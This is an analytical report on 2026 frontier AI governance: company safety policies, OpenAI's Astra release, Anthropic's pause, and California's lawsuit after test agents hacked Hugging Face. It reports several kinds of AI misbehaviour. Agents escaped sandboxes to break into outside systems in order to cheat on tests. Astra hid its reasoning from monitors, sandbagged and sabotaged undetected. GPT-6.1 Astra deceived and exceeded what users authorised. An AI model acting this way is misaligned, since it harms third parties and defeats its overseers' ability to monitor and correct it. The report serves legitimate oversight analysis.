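Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, went further and dropped some of Anthropic's commitments that were meant to hold whatever its competitors did. Anthropic justified this with its argument against pausing alone. That argument may be right, but it was equally right in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitments. The difference by 2026 was that Anthropic had more to lose by keeping them.

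That April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Every company has that freedom, and it gives outsiders nothing to check. The clarification therefore doesn't restore the promise Anthropic removed, which was to pause under stated conditions and which outsiders could have checked.

The law also enforces a different document from the policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and describes this as one submission for the law and another "for real". Keeping two documents may be sensible, because a company can promise more in a voluntary policy if it doesn't risk a fine for every lapse. But Anthropic could then weaken the policy that governs its release decisions without necessarily changing the document that California enforces.

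OpenAI's revision of April 2025 raised a similar problem. A new clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. AiNews describes the clause as balancing safety with agility in a competitive field, and notes that OpenAI's safeguards must also remain more protective than the industry norm.

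That condition protects less than it seems to, because the norm can fall. If the imaginary company's filter blocks 95% of weapons requests and a rival releases a model that blocks 70%, the company could lower its own minimum to 80% and still be the more careful of the two. The rival could then cite that new minimum when it next revises its own.

The clause does address a real problem. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, strict limits on one more model may inconvenience honest users without protecting anyone. Anthropic involves its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in judging when that point has come, while OpenAI leaves the decision to executives unless the board's committee steps in.

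### Astra, from possible to confirmed danger

OpenAI handled Astra more cautiously than its rules strictly required at first. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It based this conclusion on a few days of tests and expert opinion. It paused some internal work on Astra and said it would ask government agencies and some AI safety organisations to test the model.

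The pauses soon spread beyond Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on August 28. Fortune (2026) reported that meeting the new security standards took "substantial engineering work".

When OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1, it disclosed that the model had found and used two previously unknown security flaws during one test. In the same announcement, it judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Two days later it began releasing the model, first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT customers and developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

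OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating and approved its safeguards at the same time, so Astra was never officially a Critical model without adequate protection. During August, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. Arguably, the framework's halt on developing Critical models should have applied as soon as the company suspected that Astra was Critical. OpenAI did take many of the right precautions early, but a less careful company could follow the same sequence and delay the rating until it was ready to launch.

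Some of the evidence supported the release. In tests of attempts to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, built by OpenAI, models could cheat on very hard tasks by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in public products, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

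However, Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that it had asked the model to hide in these tests. Still, the finding weakens the other evidence, because a model that can hide its behavior may seem safer in tests than it is.

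OpenAI went ahead with the release despite the weakness, which it disclosed the same day, and so publicly accepted a residual risk. Under the framework, the decision to accept it belonged to the chief executive or a delegate. OpenAI's posts do not name the person who made that decision or report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, briefed reporters on the rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), but that does not show that she made the decision.

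### GPT-6.1 Astra

Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in October. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to exceed what users had authorised.

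The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, but these faults concern a model's behaviour. After a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI promised to let problems with honesty and reliability block a launch. Its treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise and is the best public example so far of OpenAI stopping a nearly finished model because of how it behaved.

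The refusal was embarrassing because it came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, but it probably hurt the company less than it seemed to. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models the week before and was about to release more. Seven weeks later, customers had GPT-6.2 Astra. The same decision would have been much harder for a company with one product and an impatient investor.

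Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the company's researchers had raised the concerns. It is unclear from either account whether Jain could have stopped the release if Altman had wanted it, which makes the safety lead's power hard to judge.

### Anthropic's pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company's safeguards were not yet strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and planned to move more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei said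 no particular incident had caused the training delay.

He described six weeks as "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading proves little, but it weakens the claim that shareholders will always punish a delay.

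Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to develop later ones. The wait restricts internal use, which most approval rules treat lightly, and gives staff time to find a fault before the model can pass it on to its successors or hide it in their code. Amodei wants a law to extend the wait to between 60 and 90 days, which suggests he doesn't consider 14 days enough. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

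News reports attribute these decisions to Amodei and the company. Neither WSOC-TV nor Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust. If a release needs the approval of both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Amodei could stop one alone. Ending the pause will be a better test of the approval process, because somebody will have to decide that the safeguards have improved enough while customers are waiting.

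Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic comes to believe that it can't build AI safely, but thezvi objects that he doesn't explain how the company would find this out. Anthropic could partly answer the objection with a written condition. For example, it could publish the test result its misuse filters must achieve before general releases resume, and ask METR to confirm it.

### The Hugging Face attack

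In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but some escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for material that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

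The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said that the agents reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of this kind, and reported no effect on customers' other models or data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

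OpenAI later said that several models were involved, mainly an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated an unreleased model that was central to the attack, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. In September, OpenAI said that tests run after the attack suggested the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it.

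Even if OpenAI is right about that, those safeguards were off during the test, so they protected nobody. Companies have a good reason to switch them off, because testers learn very little about what a model could do if it refuses to attack anything. But this meant OpenAI had to run a dangerous model without special safeguards to find out whether it needed them. Release approval comes after this step, because the people who give it need the test results.

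Most approval rules also apply only when a model is promoted to wider use, which doesn't include testing. At the imaginary company, checkpoint 14-C would need Adler's signature before the public could use it, even for recipes, but a researcher could give it hacking tools and an ambitious goal without asking anyone. The people at risk would be strangers whose computers the model could reach, and who hadn't agreed to the test and didn't know about it.

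A company could close this gap by requiring approval for the riskiest tests. The approval form could be short, listing which safeguards are off, what the model can reach, who is watching it and what would make them stop the test. Someone outside the testing team should sign it, and a warning during the test should suspend the approval until the signer has looked at the evidence. Under this rule, OpenAI would have needed the agreement of someone outside the team to resume testing on July 7.

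OpenAI has since moved some checks earlier. It now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, and it announced universal monitoring of Astra's agents, including during training and evaluation. Amodei proposes that companies across the industry assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and that regulators be able to block any stage that presents an unacceptable risk.

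Earlier checks won't help much if nobody acts on an alarm. California alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during a training run. OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. A fast control such as OpenAI's "control room" also needs someone there to give the order.

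KTVU lists similar failures during testing at three other developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. A Meta model gained internet access through a faulty setting during a security firm's test and hacked another company. Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. The mistakes at all four companies seem related, probably because each company treated a test as a safe place to put a dangerous model and had stopped checking whether it was.

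### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

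IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains the suit's two legal claims. Bonta accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

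Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported 27 such cases by the time he sued, so a board member or outside assessor who relied on the public reports would have known about only a third of them. An agent can escape its limits without harming anyone, so these cases were not necessarily successful attacks.

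Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem, and would keep working with Bonta's office. The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta support his point about the industry, but they don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

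The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two would owe $400,000 together, a tiny sum for OpenAI, though the court might count violations differently. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the conduct and change its business practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

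An order of that kind could affect approvals more than the money would. A judge might, for example, require a named person outside the research team to approve any test that runs a dangerous model with its safeguards off. The suit names the Foundation as well as the company. The Foundation's safety committee can already halt a release, so the case may also reveal what that committee knew before OpenAI resumed testing.
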